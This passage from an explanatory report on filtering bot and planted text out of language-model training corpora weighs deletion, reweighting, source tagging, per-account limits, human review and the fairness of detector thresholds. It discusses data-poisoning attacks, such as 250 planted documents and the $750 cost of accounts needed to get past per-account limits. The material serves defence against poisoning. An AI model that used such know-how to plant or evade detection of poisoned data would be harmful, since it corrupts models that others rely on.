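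For either purpose, a filter would remove more human text as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues' corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so a 2% false positive rate would remove about 120 million human tokens from the smallest and 5.2 billion from the largest. A general surplus of bot text would grow at the same pace, so the filter would also remove more of it. But the case for using a general author filter against planted text weakens as the corpus grows, because the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens whatever the size of the corpus. Even a filter that caught every poisoned document would discard about 290 human tokens for each poisoned token in the smallest corpus and 12,000 in the largest.

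### Giving doubtful text less weight

A builder can make suspicious text appear less often in training instead of deleting it. Suppose a filter flags 90% of bot text, 20% of a minority group's text and 2% of everyone else's, and the builder gives flagged text a quarter of its normal weight. This removes less of the group's text than deletion would (15% instead of 20%), but it leaves nearly a third of the bot text instead of a tenth.

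If harm and value were strictly proportional to the amount of text, giving text partial weight would never beat the better choice between keeping it and removing it. Partial weight makes more sense when the first examples matter most, as they probably do for a rare dialect, or when the builder doesn't trust the probabilities.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They repeatedly fine-tuned each model on a mixture of Wikipedia text and text generated in earlier rounds. An AI-text detector estimated the probability that each text was machine-written, and they sampled texts with low probabilities more often. Models trained on the whole mixture got worse over nine rounds, while those trained on the weighted sample did not.

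When half the mixture was human text, the weighted models even did better than models trained on the human text alone, though they also saw more examples. The detector was 95% accurate on familiar kinds of text and 86% accurate on new ones. These results are the best evidence for using an uncertain score, but they come from fine-tuning models of at most 360 million parameters. Drayson and colleagues did not measure which people's writing was given less weight.

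### Tagging the source

A builder can also keep all the text and mark where it came from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with junk, with seven junk tokens for every useful one. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the models could store by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful text shrank that reduction to a factor of two, even without any explanation of what the token meant.

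Tags can help on real web text too. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's web address before its text, then leaving the addresses out in a final phase so that the model can work without them. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality-score tags made no noticeable difference, which suggests that bot-score tags may not help either. Tests with scrambled addresses suggest that the main benefit comes from grouping texts by source, so an anonymous account number might work better than a bot score.

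Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that tags improved results on long prompts but not on short ones, because the model became worse at inferring the kind of text from a few words. A model might learn to imitate wrongly tagged people less often, even though their writing stays in the corpus. None of these experiments tagged text by whether its author was authentic.

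Builders can also use tags to find the cause of a problem after training. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the data source behind an answer when a special token appears in the prompt. If this worked for doubtful accounts, a builder could keep their text and remove a source only after it had caused a problem.

### Limiting each account

Limiting how much each account can contribute doesn't require a bot detector, but it is a weak defence against planted text. With a limit of ten documents per account, an attacker needs only 25 accounts to supply 250 documents. At $30 each, which is what an iris-scanned identity once cost in China, the accounts would cost $750.

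The limit works much better when the surplus comes from a few very active accounts. One user created more than a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, and a limit of 1,000 would remove about 99.9% of them. Prolific human writers would lose only what they wrote above the limit, whereas the rule used for TimeLMs dropped everything by the most active 1% of users. But the limit requires usernames, and someone with accounts on several sites could exceed it unnoticed. Apparently no one has published an experiment comparing models trained with and without such a limit.

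### Human review

If a filter flagged 2% of the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's deduplication, it would flag 194 million, too many for people to review individually. Reviewers could instead look at clusters of accounts that post the same text or act together, since one decision may then apply to thousands of posts.

*TraceGuard* (2026) offers some evidence for looking at groups. It searches image-and-text data for patterns that poisoned examples share, and suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations. It also removed some good examples from unpoisoned collections, so a shared pattern alone doesn't prove an attack.

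Reviewers also differ greatly in skill. Kirichenko cites a study in which five people who used language models daily misjudged one of 300 articles, and a Japanese survey in which participants recognised human text only 31.5% of the time. He also cites an experiment in which the label "AI" influenced people's judgements more than the text did, so reviewers should not see the detector's score before they decide.

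*BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) combines several detectors trained on more than 1.2 million accounts to estimate the share of bots in a Twitter community, which makes it suited to choosing which communities to examine. In ten test communities, it overestimated that share by only 3.9%. It classified just 73.1% of individual accounts correctly, but many of its errors cancelled out in the total.

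Tan and colleagues recommend BotPercent for screening, "not as an ultimate decision maker", and want human moderators involved before anyone suspends an account. They also warn that it may flag new users more often. A corpus builder could use it to find communities with many bots and leave decisions about individual accounts to reviewers.

### Why one threshold treats groups unequally

A threshold that suits one kind of text may be much too strict or too lenient for another. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set a threshold for the AI-text detector Binoculars to flag 5% of 200-token human passages. The same threshold flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. The score is an average over tokens, and an average of 10 varies more by chance than an average of 200, so more of the short human texts fall beyond the threshold.

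Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 10.5% of the 10-token machine texts and 59% of the 200-token ones. Janga and Zhan suggest giving no verdict at lengths where a detector catches too few machine texts. Without a verdict, a corpus builder would usually keep the text.

Ozaman had better results with length-specific thresholds in Kazakh. The thresholds reduced the false positive rate on 50-word excerpts from 5.6% to 1.5%, and the detector still caught 79% of the machine-written excerpts.

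Separate thresholds for groups of people are harder to apply, because a text's length is obvious but its author's first language usually isn't. They also can't remove the errors caused by overlap between a group's writing and machine text. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, proves that for any detector that judges a single text by its wording,

group's false positive rate ≥ recall − distance

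The distance between the group's writing and the language model's ranges from 0, when the same kinds of text appear equally often in both, to 1, when the two never overlap. At a distance of 0.5, a detector that catches 80% of machine text must also flag at least 30% of the group's writing. The distance is hard to measure, so Garland recommends testing detectors on known human writing from each group. Account data could reduce the problem by adding evidence beyond the wording.

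Another conflict arises when bots are more common in one group than in another. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three possible conditions for a fair score. The score should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the accounts scoring 0.3 are bots whichever group they belong to. The average score for humans should be the same in every group, and so should the average score for bots. All three conditions can hold only if the score is perfect or bots are equally common in every group.

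The reason is simple. Let b be a group's base rate, s the average score of its bots and h the average score of its humans. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b:

b = b × s + (1 − b) × h, so b ÷ (1 − b) = h ÷ (1 − s)

If s and h are the same in two groups, b must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, where s is 1 and h is 0, so the division is impossible.

Chouldechova's formula shows the same conflict once a builder sets a threshold. Suppose bots make up 5% of accounts in one language and 30% in another, and a filter has 80% precision and 70% recall in both. It wrongly flags 0.9% of the humans in the first language and 7.5% in the second. People who write in the second language lose more of their writing because more bots use that language. If the builder instead holds the false positive rate at 2% in both, with the same recall, precision is 65% in the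 first language and 94% in the second.

A builder who wants to preserve the mix of human voices should care more about equal false positive rates, since these determine how each group's share changes. Reich and Vijaykumar show that a calibrated score can sometimes still lead to decisions with equal error rates. In this example, with a cutoff of 50%, such a score could produce a filter with 70% recall and a false positive rate below 3.7% in both languages. Reaching that accuracy requires good data, and few bot detectors have come close to it on unfamiliar accounts.

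### Testing a filter before using it

An audit should begin with known human authors, sampled separately by language and group, and should include both occasional and very active writers. With about 1,000 people per group, it could measure a false positive rate of 2% to within roughly one percentage point. If it found no errors among 300 people, the true rate could still be 1%.

Volunteers may differ from the people in the corpus, so the builder should also check a random sample of flagged accounts by hand. Mixing in some unflagged accounts would keep reviewers from knowing what the filter decided. The results should include the cases reviewers couldn't agree on.

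The audit also has to count how much text each group loses, not just how many accounts. Lucy and colleagues offer a model for this in their study of how website creators describe themselves. Their country labels were right for about 91% of sites. They left out race and gender, which people state less often, because guessing them could introduce errors.

To measure recall, the builder needs bots collected separately from the training data, including recent ones that write with language models. These bots should come from campaigns the detector has never seen, since accounts from one campaign tend to resemble each other. Researchers who run their own bots, as in the DartPost experiment, can be certain of the labels, but those bots may not behave like the ones real operators use.

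Finally, the builder should train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered one. A third model, trained after removing the same amount of text at random, would separate the filter's effect from the effect of having less data. The tests should measure how well each model predicts writing by different groups and how far known planted posts shift its preferences. Graf and colleagues trained each 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four GPU servers, so a developer of large models could easily run a first test. The developer would need to repeat it with larger models, because Mohri and colleagues found that filters that helped small models could make larger ones worse.
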